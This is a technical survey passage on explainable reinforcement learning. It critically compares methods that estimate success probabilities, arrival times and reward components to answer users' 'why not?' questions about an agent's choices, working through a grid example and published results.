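The success flag $\varphi$ is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. There is no discount factor, so distance from the goal doesn't reduce the result. In the grid, the value of the last step before the goal settles at 1, and then so do the values of the earlier steps, back to the start. East and north both correctly get 100%, provided the agent tries both often enough.

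The estimate takes time to converge. With the paper's learning rate of 0.3 and all values starting at 0, the first successful run along the corridor raises only the value of the last step, to 0.3. The value at the start stays at 0 until the seventh run. After that, older runs gradually lose their influence as new ones are added, so early failures don't lower the estimate for hundreds of runs as they do in the counts.

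Actions that the agent has stopped trying keep their old estimates, which is a problem because users tend to ask about those actions. In the six-room task with straying moves, the paper describes a room where moving left takes the robot off the floor 90% of the time, so the move's chance of success can't exceed 10%. Counting gave an estimate of 4.8%, but the learned estimate was 14.6%.

The same kind of update could learn a move count. Instead of using a success flag, the program would add 1 for every move, and in the grid the values would settle at 7 and 10. This is untested in the sources here, but it is the same as the undiscounted case above, except that the count is learned separately so the designer can choose any reward for the agent. In tasks where the agent can fail, a low count could be misleading, because a run that ends quickly in a black hole is also short.

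When there are too many states for a table, a second neural network can replace it. *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment* (Portugal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) tried this in a car-racing game. At the end of training, the network's average estimate for completing the lap was about 75%. But according to the printed algorithm, the network was trained on the game's discounted rewards, not on a success flag, and its output was squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. That makes its estimate closer to a rescaled Q-value than to a probability of success, so it isn't clear that 75% is related to how many laps the car would finish.

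### Calculating the chance from the Q-value

The cheapest estimate needs no extra table and no extra training. *Explainable robotic systems* calculates it from the Q-value:

$$\hat P_s = (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q}{R} + 1\right)$$

Results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. The designer sets $\sigma$ to the share of moves that don't go as intended, which is 0 in the grid. The formula then gives ½ log₁₀ 0.531 + 1 = 86% for going east and 79% for going north, although both paths are certain to reach the goal.

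The formula fails because it only measures the distance $n$. With a discount factor of 0.9, it amounts to $1 - n/43.7$, so each step lowers the result by 2.3 percentage points, whether or not the step is dangerous. A safe path of 45 moves gets 0%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the grid's two paths get 99% and 98%, although the floor is the same.

The researchers chose this form so that the curve would resemble the results of their other two methods and stay in a plausible range. Neither the factor of ½ nor the added 1 follows from the rules of probability. In the six-room task, the curve closely resembled those results, perhaps because each additional move there is another chance to leave the floor. There is no reason to expect the same resemblance in a task where distance and danger are unrelated.

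The correction for straying moves doesn't help much. It multiplies the result by the same factor for a 1-move path as for a 10-move path, although the agent has ten times as many chances to stray on the longer path. The Q-value also already reflects those risks, so the formula counts them twice.

When the robot moves left off the floor, where the chance of success is at most 10%, the paper reports 22.7% from the formula, but applying the formula to the printed Q-value of 0.1202 gives 49%. The difference probably arises because the paper reports averages over 20 robots. A robot with a Q-value of zero or less counts as 0% when percentages are averaged, but that 0% is lost when the Q-values are averaged first. The order of averaging matters only when comparing the formula with published figures, since a program that explains a single robot doesn't average.

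The published comparisons in words inherit these problems. In Cruz and colleagues' example, the robot explains that it didn't move right because moving right has an 89.7% probability of reaching the table, while moving left has 95.8%. The routes are the same length and equally risky, so the two figures should be equal. The formula reproduces the 89.7% from the Q-value of 0.621, but it gives 93.6% for 0.744, not 95.8%. In the car-racing game, a variant of the formula gave about 62%, while the trained network gave 75%, so a passenger's impression of the same car would differ noticeably depending on which method the designer had installed.

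### Negative values and tasks without an end

Some tasks have no final reward to put in the formula. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* replaces $R$ with the largest reward the agent can get in a single step. For the alien-shooting agents with Q-values around 7, this gives probabilities of success between 67.8% and 68.8%. Since these agents had all learned to destroy the swarm, it's unclear what the remaining 32% or so represents.

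The result also depends heavily on which reward is taken as the largest. The printed percentages fit a maximum of 30, the reward for an alien in the top row. But the game sometimes shows an extra ship worth 200, and using that as the maximum would give about 27% for the same agents.

The researchers note that the percentages for different actions are too similar to support a comparison. They suspect that in this game the agent can still win after any single action. If so, the similarity is informative, and an accurate answer to "Why didn't you move left?" would be that the choice hardly affects the agent's chance of winning.

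Negative Q-values are a more basic obstacle because they have no logarithm, and they occur even in small tasks. In Cruz's 3-by-4 grid, going down has a Q-value of −0.181, although its chance of success, estimated from the counts, is 73.6%.

*Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, by Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter, rescales an action's value to estimate its chance of success. It tests the method on a simulated drone that searches a 40-metre square for a mailbox, moving one metre at a time. The drone gains 100 points for finding the mailbox and 1 for getting closer, and loses 100 for trying to leave the square. In one version, the task ends when the drone finds the mailbox or after 150 moves, and the drone also loses points for lost time and for moving away from the mailbox. In the other, a new mailbox appears whenever the drone finds one,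 and the task never ends.

Before applying the formula, the program shifts and stretches the Q-values for each state:

$$Q_{norm} = \frac{(Q - Q_{min})(R - b)}{Q_{max} - Q_{min}}$$

Here $Q_{min}$ and $Q_{max}$ are the lowest and highest Q-values observed for any action in that state, and $b$ is a small constant. $R$ is the final reward if the task has an end, and otherwise the largest reward in a single step. The result is meant to be above 0 and at most $R$, but the formula as printed turns the lowest Q-value into exactly 0, which still has no logarithm. Adding $b$ to the whole expression would fix this.

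The rescaling makes the logarithm possible but discards what the formula was supposed to measure. At the start of the grid, the possible steps are east, west and north, and all three are certain to lead to the goal. Yet if the program uses only the final Q-values, east gets almost a 100% chance of success, west 74% and north 0%. If it also includes values from early training, when every Q-value was still 0, north gets 93%. The move count also fails, because the best action always looks as if the goal were one move away.

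In the paper's sample explanation for a drone near the bottom-right corner, moving left has a 97% probability of success and moving right has 88%. Schroeter and colleagues attribute these high figures to the simplicity of the task, but the formula would produce high figures in a difficult task too. An action whose Q-value lies halfway between the worst and the best gets 85%, and even one a tenth of the way up gets 50%.

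An explanation can therefore report a high chance of success even when the agent has learned nothing useful. Suppose a badly trained drone expects a penalty for every action, and the only Q-values observed in its present state are −90, −89, −88 and −87. The action with −87 gets a success probability of almost 100%, and the next two get 91% and 76%. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that the highest Q-values may still produce large probabilities if the agent hasn't learned the task properly, and they leave the problem to later work. But good training doesn't solve it, because a fully trained agent's best action also gets almost 100%, even if it succeeds only 30% of the time.

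## Comparing simulated futures over a fixed number of steps

With a simulator, a program can run both courses of action and count the moves instead of working out the number from a Q-value. Van der Waa and colleagues simulate the agent's policy and the alternative policy from the same state for a fixed number of steps, which produces two lists of states and actions. If there is no simulator, the program can learn one from experience.

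The program then translates both lists into terms the designer has chosen, such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap", and removes whatever the lists share. If both runs pass the forest but only the alternative ends in a trap, the explanation mentions the trap but not the forest. This works badly for the grid because both runs reach the goal. The program would remove the arrival, and with it the difference between arriving at move 7 and at move 10, unless it also kept the step numbers.

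### Where the simulation stops

On the grid, the result depends on how many steps the program simulates:

| Steps simulated | Return of the agent's path | Return of the user's path | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.531 | 0.387 | 0.144 |

When the comparison stops after 8 steps, the user's path looks worthless even though it is two moves from the goal, and the measured gap between the paths is almost four times too large.

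A short simulation can even favour the wrong path. Suppose the third square of the northern route holds a coin worth 0.1. The agent still goes east, because the corridor is worth 0.531 and the whole northern route is worth only 0.468. But a 6-step simulation gives 0.081 for north and 0 for east, so the agent seems to have made a mistake.

The rule from van der Waa and colleagues, to simulate at least $3\sigma$ steps, doesn't prevent this. The rule covers only the part of the run where the user's suggestion affects the agent, and the consequences may come later. In the repaired version of the method with $\sigma$ = 3, the agent completes the northern route in 10 moves, but the rule requires simulating only 9. The weight on the suggestion also depends on the distance from the starting state rather than on the number of steps, so if an agent circles near the start, the suggestion keeps affecting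 it for more than $3\sigma$ steps.

In tasks where rewards keep coming, the discount factor shows how much a simulation may miss. The first $h$ steps carry a share of $1-\gamma^h$ of the total discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, ten steps carry 65% of it. With 0.99, they carry only 9.6%, and it takes 299 steps to reach 95%. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding bound on the missing return:

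$$|v^h(s) - v(s)| \le \gamma^h\, \frac{R_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $v^h$ is the expected return over $h$ steps, $v$ is the full expected return and $R_{max}$ is the largest possible absolute reward. If $R_{max}$ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a 10-step simulation could, in the worst case, miss up to 90 points out of a possible 100. If the two courses differ only in their first five steps, the same simulation captures the whole difference, whatever the discount factor.

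### Simulating to the end, or estimating the rest

The obvious remedy is to simulate both courses of action until each reaches the goal or a maximum number of steps. If a run stops at a maximum of 50 steps without reaching the goal, the program can report that the agent doesn't arrive "within 50 moves", but the run doesn't show that the agent would never arrive.

The maximum number of steps has to allow for bad luck. De Asis and colleagues built a slippery maze in which a random action replaces the agent's choice 75% of the time. The shortest path takes 14 steps, but even the best policy needs 61.77 steps on average, so a maximum of 50 would cut off many ordinary runs. The program also shouldn't report only the average of the runs that finish. If a route takes either 2 moves or 20, with equal odds, and the maximum is 15, the finished runs all take 2 moves, so the program should also report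 that half of the runs didn't finish.

Some runs never finish because the agent gets stuck in a loop. If nothing is random and the policy depends only on the current state, the agent will loop forever once a state repeats after the user's instructions have run out, so the program can stop there. If the world is random, the agent may still escape the loop. Loops are a particular risk in the alternative future, which may take the agent to states it rarely saw in training. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) gives the example of a simulated taxi that would stay stuck in the same state if it took the second-best action.

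Other tasks have no end, so the explanation has to name a period, such as "over the next 50 steps". The program can stop earlier if both runs reach the same state at the same time and face the same chance events from then on, since they will stay identical. In a task with many variables, the runs may rarely reach the same state.

A cheaper remedy is to stop after $h$ steps and add the agent's own estimate of what is still to come:

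$$\hat G = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i + \gamma^h V(s_h)$$

$V(s_h)$ is the value of the last simulated state, which is the highest Q-value in that state. After 6 steps in the grid, the agent's path is one move from the goal, where the value is 1, and the user's path is four moves away, where the value is 0.729. Multiplying both values by 0.9⁶ gives the correct returns of 0.531 and 0.387.

But this brings back any errors in the Q-values, and the result is again a return rather than a number of moves. It also assumes that the agent's own policy takes over when the simulation stops. In the grid without a gate, a simulation that stops after the step north therefore gives 0.430, which is the return for turning back rather than for following the user's path. To avoid this, the program should simulate all of the user's instructions before stopping.

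One could also vary the horizon and report only differences that stay the same at every length. This takes almost no extra computation, because a long run contains all the shorter ones. However, a program that tried 2, 4 and 6 steps in the grid would find a gap of 0 each time and report a tie. The check is only reliable if the longest horizon extends past the point where both runs finish, and in that case the longest run is enough by itself.

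Varying the horizon is more useful for spotting differences that appear and then disappear. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) study a taxi that has to deliver a passenger before it runs out of fuel, while traffic blocks 10% of its moves. They compare the policy's choice to go south in one state with going east. At step 5, the penalty for running out of fuel favours south, but this advantage is gone one step later because the risks are similar. By step 29, south is clearly ahead, since going east means a longer trip and a stop for fuel. An explanation based on only the first five steps would have given the user the wrong reason for the policy's correct choice.

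### Showing both futures side by side

COViz, the video method by Amitai and colleagues, runs each alternative for a small fixed number of steps (7 in their user studies). They explain that too few steps leave no time for the difference to show, while too many give later states more influence on what the viewer sees. Their test environment is a highway where agents earn rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane. It has no destination, so a run can't end on arrival. In the video, the agent's car is green, and a red rectangle that starts around it moves away as the alternative future diverges.

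In the grid, a 7-step video would show the agent entering the goal while the alternative is still three moves away. A return of 0 would not show that the alternative is close to the goal. The viewer would still have to work out how many moves are left, and a wall could make that hard.

COViz produces such a pair of futures for every state the agent visits. With 7 steps each, a run of 80 steps needs 560 extra simulated steps, all computed in advance. To summarise an agent's general behaviour, the program collects pairs from 200 runs and shows four of them. It picks the pairs with the largest difference in value between their last states:

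$$Im(s_i) = |V(s^p_{i+k}) - V(s^q_{i+k})|$$

Here $p$ marks the agent's choice, $q$ marks the alternative, and $k$ is the number of steps. This measure ignores the rewards collected on the way. After 7 steps in the grid, the agent has reached its destination and can collect no more rewards, so its last state has a value of 0, while the user's path has reached a state with a value of 0.81. The measure correctly identifies the pair as important, but if used to compare the two paths, it would rank the wrong one higher. Adding the discounted rewards already collected, as in the formula for $\hat G$, would fix this.

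Any selection of runs can also make an agent look better than it is. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) compares a new measure for picking which runs to explain with an older one based on gaps between Q-values. In Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm, every alternative to the run picked by the new measure took longer than the agent's own course, while several alternatives to the run picked by the older measure were shorter. The paper describes the second result as a confusing or incorrect explanation. But if the simulator is accurate, those shorter alternatives are real, and a user deciding whether to trust the agent would want to know about them.

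### When the outcome depends on chance

Suppose each move on the northern route carries an 8% risk of falling into a trap. The agent has a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) of surviving all ten moves, so it falls 57% of the time. But on any single move, it is much more likely to survive than to fall. A program that simulates only the most probable run therefore shows the agent arriving safely on move 10, and the user never learns about the traps.

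For environments with random transitions, Van der Waa and colleagues suggest simulating the most likely next state at every step, although they mention that one could use the full set of transition probabilities instead. Choosing the most likely state at each step doesn't always produce the most likely run. Suppose the agent goes to room A 60% of the time and to room B 40% of the time, so the program picks A. If A leads to ten equally likely exits and B to only one, each run through A has a probability of 6%, while the run through B has a probability of 40%.

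A single run can be very misleading in the slippery maze. If the random replacement is equally likely to be any of the four directions, the agent makes its intended move 44% of the time. In a straight corridor this is the most likely result of each step, so a run in which every step has its most likely result takes about 14 steps, less than a quarter of the true average.

The remedy is to simulate many runs, sampling each step at random. With 100 runs, the program would estimate the 57% risk to within about 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 runs to within about 3. Rare events need more runs, because a danger that affects 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of 100 runs.

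Luck can also distort the comparison between two courses. Suppose the floor is wet half the time, and a wet floor adds 10 moves to either route. If the program simulates the corridor on a wet day and the northern route on a dry one, it gets 17 moves against 10 and wrongly concludes that the user's path is shorter. This happens in a quarter of all independent pairs. If both runs in a pair use the same floor condition, the difference is always the correct 3 moves.

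Giving both runs the same random seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers, isn't enough to make them comparable if the agent's actions change how many of those numbers the simulator uses. In a driving simulation, the other cars might then behave differently in the two runs, and the viewer would mistake the difference for an effect of the agent's choice.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to learned simulators. Its models use what actually happened as a reference and predict what another action would have led to under the same underlying randomness. This separates the effect of an action from luck, and the purpose is to train agents rather than to explain them. The researchers found that these models are easier to learn than ordinary ones when the world's own changes are harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions. For explanations,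 the models would suit questions about the past, such as "What if you had gone north yesterday?", because yesterday's events are on record.

### When the simulator makes mistakes

A learned simulator usually predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as the input for the next one, so small errors can grow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the approximate size of the error after $H$ steps as

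$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^H}{L-1}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in a single step and $L$, here greater than 1, limits how much a difference between two states can grow in one step. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01 squares and $L$ is 1.2, the predicted position may be off by about 0.3 squares after 10 steps, but by about 12 squares after 30. Simulating further to reach the goal can therefore make the comparison worse.

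How quickly the errors grow depends on the task. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) found that the system's dynamics most strongly affected the size and shape of the error in simulated and real-world data. A horizon that works for one task may therefore be too long for another.

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested how well such simulations predict an agent's behaviour over five steps in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. A separate neural network received a simulated run and predicted the agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. With an accurate simulator, this method worked better than predicting actions from the plans of agents that plan ahead explicitly, although the plan-based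 predictions were 87% accurate for one such agent.

Chung and colleagues then made the simulator less accurate in three ways. When they shrank its neural network, it showed the agent pushing a box through a wall. When they cancelled a quarter of the agent's actions at random, the agent gradually faded from the predicted images, because the simulator could only produce one future and couldn't predict where the agent would be. When they blurred the information about the agent's position, the agent vanished entirely. Predictions of the agent's actions generally worsened more when they were based on simulated futures than when they were based on the agents' own plans. The researchers suspect that a poor simulator disrupts the agent's behaviour by presenting it with states it never met in training.

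This experiment concerned what the agent was actually going to do. Simulating the alternative is probably harder, because the simulator has had less training data on it. If the simulator for the grid was trained only on the trained agent's runs, its data includes no example of the gate shutting. It might predict that the agent can turn back after a step north, and the user would be told "9 moves" instead of 10. This error does not depend on the length of the simulation.

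*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several remedies for growing errors, including shorter simulations and ensembles, which are groups of models trained on the same task. If the models in an ensemble disagree about when the northern route reaches the goal, the program can warn the user that the prediction is uncertain. Another remedy is to correct the simulation regularly with new observations, but this doesn't help with a path that nobody takes, since there is nothing to observe.

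### Learning a separate value for each horizon

Fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning, the method of De Asis and colleagues, avoids simulation altogether. Instead of one Q-value per action, the program learns one for each number of steps. To explain a given policy, it can use the update

$$Q^h(s,a) \leftarrow Q^h(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\, Q^{h-1}(s',a') - Q^h(s,a)\big)$$

where $Q^h$ is the expected return over the next $h$ steps, $a'$ is the action the agent's policy would take in the next state, and $Q^0$ is always 0. The 7-step value therefore builds on the 6-step value, which builds on the 5-step value, and so on.

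In the grid, the value of going east is 0 for horizons of up to 6 moves and 0.531 from 7 moves on. The value of going north is 0 for horizons of up to 9 moves and rises to 0.387 at 10. Subtracting each value from the next shows when the reward arrives, so the program can report 7 moves for east and 10 for north without taking a logarithm or knowing the size of the final reward.

The method can also separate the distance to the goal from the chance of reaching it. If the program replaces the reward with a success flag and doesn't discount, $Q^h$ becomes the probability of reaching the goal within $h$ moves. For the corridor with a trapdoor that ends one run in five, this probability is 80% from move 7 on. For the route that takes either 2 or 20 moves, it is 50% from move 2 through move 19 and 100% from move 20 on.

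De Asis and colleagues developed the method to make training more stable. Their main version uses the best available action in the next state instead of the policy's action, which can mislead a user. For example, with the coin worth 0.1 on the northern route, that version gives going east a 5-step value of 0.066 because the agent could turn back and collect the coin on move 5, even though the trained agent would not do so.

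This method needs one table or network output for every horizon. For a fixed policy, the program can learn only every tenth value, which cuts the operations per step for a horizon of 100 from 100 to 19. It can then report the arrival time only to within ten moves, so in the grid it would describe both paths as arriving "within 10 moves".

Ruggeri and colleagues turn these values into explanations. In the taxi task, their program learns the probability of events such as a pickup, a drop-off or running out of fuel at each future step. These probabilities show the user how one unit of fuel changes the plan. With 10 units, the passenger will most likely get out at step 9 or 10, but with 9 units, the taxi usually refuels first and the drop-off comes after step 18.

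The researchers checked these probabilities against exact calculations and called the explanations reliable and trustworthy. For drop-offs, the typical error was about one percentage point. But the largest error averaged 12 points for actions the policy had chosen and 44 points for actions it had not, which are the ones users ask about when they ask "Why not?" These users may therefore get a badly wrong estimate even though the typical error is small.

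### Predicting each of the next rewards

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, have the agent itself predict when rewards will arrive. Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, changes the last layer of the agent's neural network so that it produces $N+1$ numbers for each action instead of one. The first $N$ are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next $N$ steps, and the last is the expected discounted sum of all later rewards. The numbers add up to the ordinary Q-value, and the agent picks the action with the highest sum.

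With $N$ = 8 in the grid, the network would ideally give 0.531 in the seventh place for going east and 0 everywhere else. For going north, it would give eight zeros and then 0.387 for everything after the eighth step. Unlike an 8-step simulation, this keeps the correct gap of 0.144 between the two actions, although it doesn't show when the northern route reaches its reward.

To train the network, the program compares each of its outputs with a separate target. If $q_0$ to $q_{N-1}$ are the expected rewards and $q_N$ is the rest, the targets after one step are

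$$y_0 = r, \qquad y_i = \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s',a'), \qquad y_N = \gamma\,\big(q_{N-1}(s',a') + q_N(s',a')\big)$$

where $i$ runs from 1 to $N-1$ and $a'$ is the best action in the next state. The reward that is five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move, so every prediction shifts by one place. The last two merge, because both lie beyond the first $N$ steps when seen from the earlier state. The loss is the average squared difference between outputs and targets. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the sum, but the network then failed to learn the individual rewards. This makes sense, since many different sequences have the same sum.

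Each output can stand for a group of $w$ steps, so that the same number of outputs covers more steps. With $w = 5$, six outputs cover 30 steps. In the grid, however, moves 7 and 10 would then fall into the same group, and the user couldn't tell that one path is quicker.

The researchers retrained existing agents for three Atari games, which took about seven hours per agent. With $N$ = 25, the new agents scored as follows:

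| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores suggest that the method does little harm to play. They don't show that it improves play, because they come from a single training seed and the new agents had extra training. The new agents trained about 10% more slowly than ordinary agents.

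The explanations describe the retrained agent, which may not act exactly like the original. *TalkToAgent* avoids this by simulating future rewards, as van der Waa and colleagues did, which requires a simulator but no retraining.

Towers and colleagues used $N$ = 40 for their example explanations. The Space Invaders agent expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps, and the Breakout agent about every 15. The games' rewards were limited to between −1 and 1, so in these examples an expected reward of 0.8 means an 80% chance of scoring at that step. Rewards expected soon appear as sharp peaks, while later ones spread over several steps because their timing is less certain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 40 steps carry only a third of the total weight. The last output covers the rest without showing when those rewards are expected.

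The method can also compare two actions. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers compared firing with doing nothing. The difference in expected reward peaks in favour of firing, peaks soon afterwards in favour of waiting, and then stays close to zero. They infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire a moment later and get the same reward slightly late. If the simulation had stopped between the two peaks, the agent would have appeared to lose the whole reward by waiting.

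## Separating the value into named rewards, costs and events

Comparing move counts makes the agent's choice look wrong when it has a good reason to take the longer path. Suppose the fourth square of the corridor holds a trap that gives the agent a penalty of 0.25 but lets it walk on. The penalty is discounted over three steps, so it lowers the value of going east by 0.25 × 0.9³ = 0.182, from 0.531 to 0.349. Going north is still worth 0.387, so the agent now takes the 10-move path. If a user asks "Why not the corridor?" and the program replies "Mine takes 10 moves, yours takes 7", the reply is true but supports taking the corridor, because it leaves out the trap.

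Converting the Q-values into moves fails too, as it did with the coin, because it gives 11 moves for the corridor.

Both problems go away if the program keeps the two kinds of reward apart:

| | Goal | Trap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.531 | −0.182 | 0.349 |
| North | 0.387 | 0 | 0.387 |
| North minus east | −0.144 | +0.182 | +0.038 |

Both paths are certain to reach the goal, so the goal column differs only because of time, while the trap column measures the danger. Going north loses 0.144 by arriving later and gains 0.182 by avoiding the trap. The program can again convert value into moves if it uses only the goal column, which gives 7 moves for the shorter path and 10 for the northern one. The user can then learn that the agent's path takes three more moves but avoids a trap.

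### One Q-value for each kind of reward

This method, reward decomposition, comes from Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. The designer names the components of the reward, and the agent receives them as a list instead of a single number. It learns a Q-value $Q_c$ for each component $c$ and picks the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

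The parts add up to the ordinary Q-value because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extends this to weighted components. The designer can change the weights without changing what each component predicts for a given policy. In the grid, halving the trap's weight raises the value of going east to 0.440, and the agent would take the corridor again. The program could also tell the user that the agent avoids the trap only because its penalty is more than about 0.2. In bigger tasks, new weights may also change the agent's later actions, and it would then have to relearn the components.

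HRA, an older method developed to speed up learning, can learn the components incorrectly because it trains each one as if the agent were optimizing only that component. In the grid, the goal component is calculated as if the agent will walk through the trap, and the trap component as if it will stay away. On the square in front of the trap, moving forward is worth 0.729 − 0.25 = 0.479. Stepping back is worth 0.590, because that value still includes the goal reward but not the trap penalty, so the agent steps back. One square further back, the goal component is higher for moving forward and the trap still counts as avoidable, so the agent turns round again. It would walk back and forth forever, because its values are based on it both walking through the trap and avoiding it, which is impossible.

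Juozapaitis and colleagues saw something similar in a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. An HRA agent standing directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall. The gold component scored this move as if the agent could still fetch the gold, and the treasure component scored it as if the agent could still take the treasure. Taking the treasure at once, by contrast, would have ended the run.

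Their own method, drQ, first finds the action $a^+$ with the highest total in the next state, and then uses that action to update every component:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+) - Q_c(s,a)\big)$$

All components now describe the same future. The researchers proved that values stored in a table converge to the correct ones. In the cliff grid, which was small enough for them to calculate the true values, a neural-network version also ended with almost no error, while HRA's error stayed large.

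The components can reveal faults that are not visible in the total value. In the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, the designers had added small rewards for flying slowly and close to the landing pad, to guide the agent's learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that these rewards dominated the trained agent's decisions even near the ground, where they expected the danger of crashing to matter most. They also noticed that HRA predicted large positive values for components that could only bring penalties, and traced this to the program that adjusts the network's weights, which had produced small errors early on that later updates amplified.

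### The fewest reasons that justify a choice

To compare two actions, the program subtracts one action's components from the other's, as in the last row of the table above. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from an Atari game in which the agent moves left instead of moving left and firing. Moving left is 0.396 better for the reward connected with a gopher and 0.047 worse for the one connected with the ground. The paper attributes the choice to the gopher because 0.396 is the larger number. That's correct here, but an action is better only if its advantages outweigh its disadvantages. If the differences were 0.1 and −0.2, 0.1 would still be the larger number, but the action would be worse.

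If there are only two components, the program can report both. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) draws one bar for each component. But some agents have more than ten, and a user doesn't want to read them all. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore select a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined.

Suppose a delivery robot compares its route with another and finds these differences:

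| Component | Advantage of the robot's route |
|---|---|
| Collisions | +0.30 |
| Battery | +0.12 |
| Smooth ride | +0.03 |
| Noise | −0.03 |
| Time | −0.32 |

The disadvantages add up to 0.35. Fewer collisions alone don't outweigh them, but fewer collisions and saved battery together are worth 0.42, so the program can leave out the smooth ride. It then looks for the disadvantages that make both of these advantages necessary. Without the smaller of the two, the other would be worth 0.30. The extra time alone exceeds that, so the program can also leave out the noise. It tells the user that the route takes longer but saves battery and avoids collisions.

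If the chosen action has no disadvantages, Juozapaitis and colleagues say that the set is empty, so the user learns that the action is better or equal in every respect. Their formula would instead select the largest advantage, because the selected advantages must add up to more than 0 and an empty set adds up to 0. I think the formula gives the more useful answer, since the user asked for a reason.

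The selection depends on how the designer divided the reward. If the designer had split collisions into collisions with people and collisions with furniture, worth 0.15 each, the smallest sufficient set would have three members instead of two, even though the route was the same. Component names can also mislead. In the trap grid, the disadvantage of going north belongs to the component "goal", and printing "worse for the goal" would suggest that the agent might not get there. The designer has to know that this component measures delay. If the corridor had a trapdoor, the component would also reflect the chance of failure.

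### Forecasts that the agent has to use

People may care about things that aren't rewards, such as how long a robot stays in a certain room. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, let the designer choose any features that people understand. The agent learns to forecast the total of each feature if it takes a given action and then follows its own policy. A second network, the combining function $C$, turns these forecasts into the Q-value:

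$$Q(s,a) = C\big(F_1(s,a), \dots, F_n(s,a)\big)$$

Here $F_i$ is the forecast for feature $i$. In the grid, the features could be moves and traps. Without discounting, the ideal forecasts are 7 moves and one trap for going east, and 10 moves and no traps for going north. The combining function would have to learn to map the forecasts for east to 0.349 and those for north to 0.387. The user directly sees the same numbers of moves and traps that the agent used to make its choice.

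A program could also make such forecasts for an ordinary agent, but the agent might not use them to choose its actions. For example, it might avoid the corridor because of an error in its network, and the forecast of a trap would then be a plausible explanation but not the actual cause. An agent with embedded self-predictions computes its Q-values from the forecasts alone.

Training is circular because the forecasts describe the policy, which itself depends on the forecasts. Lin and colleagues update both together from the same recorded steps. They train the combining function on rewards, as in ordinary Q-learning, and the forecasts on the features. In Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, a game about balancing a pole on a cart, the agents did as well as ordinary agents after about the same amount of training. In Tug of War, a strategy game based on StarCraft 2, an agent with 17 features won nearly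 100% of its games. Lin and colleagues also checked the forecasts using simulated runs and found that the errors were small by the end of training in all three games.

The explanation must also include how much each forecast contributed to the choice. This is easy to calculate if the combining function adds up weighted forecasts. If it doesn't, Lin and colleagues use *integrated gradients*. This method gradually changes all forecasts from those of the rejected action to those of the chosen one and measures how much the change in each forecast adds to the value. Suppose the value is the number of parcels delivered times the price per parcel. The chosen action promises 3 parcels at 4 each, for a value of 12, and the rejected one 2 parcels at 2 each, for a value of 4. Between the two, the average price is 3 and the average number of parcels is 2.5. The extra parcel therefore contributes 1 ×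 3 = 3 and the higher price contributes 2 × 2.5 = 5, which add up to the difference of 8.

Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if the contributions add up to the difference in value. This check is useful, but different explanations can pass it. If the program had raised the number of parcels first and the price afterwards, the number of parcels would have contributed 2 and the price 6. In the opposite order, each would have contributed 4. Both of these explanations and the program's own are sound, so the program shouldn't report to users that the price was "exactly 5/8 of the reason".

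A sound explanation can also report a bad reason for an action, which helps people find faults in the agent. When the cart was near the right edge, the Cart Pole agent pushed left, and the explanation correctly cited the edge. Lin and colleagues then mirrored the situation, placing the cart near the left edge, and the agent still pushed left because it gave too much weight to the angle of the pole. They suggest that it had rarely met such situations on the left during training. In Tug of War, an agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent because it barely defended its lower base. Its forecasts predicted that a better defence would help, but they predicted a larger benefit from saving money for an attack in the upper lane.

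### Recording the expected future during training

Embedded self-predictions have to be part of the agent from the start. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield argue that there is no general way to work out from an ordinary agent's Q-values which future it expects. According to their theorem, no method can reliably recover that future afterwards when a task has several optimal policies.

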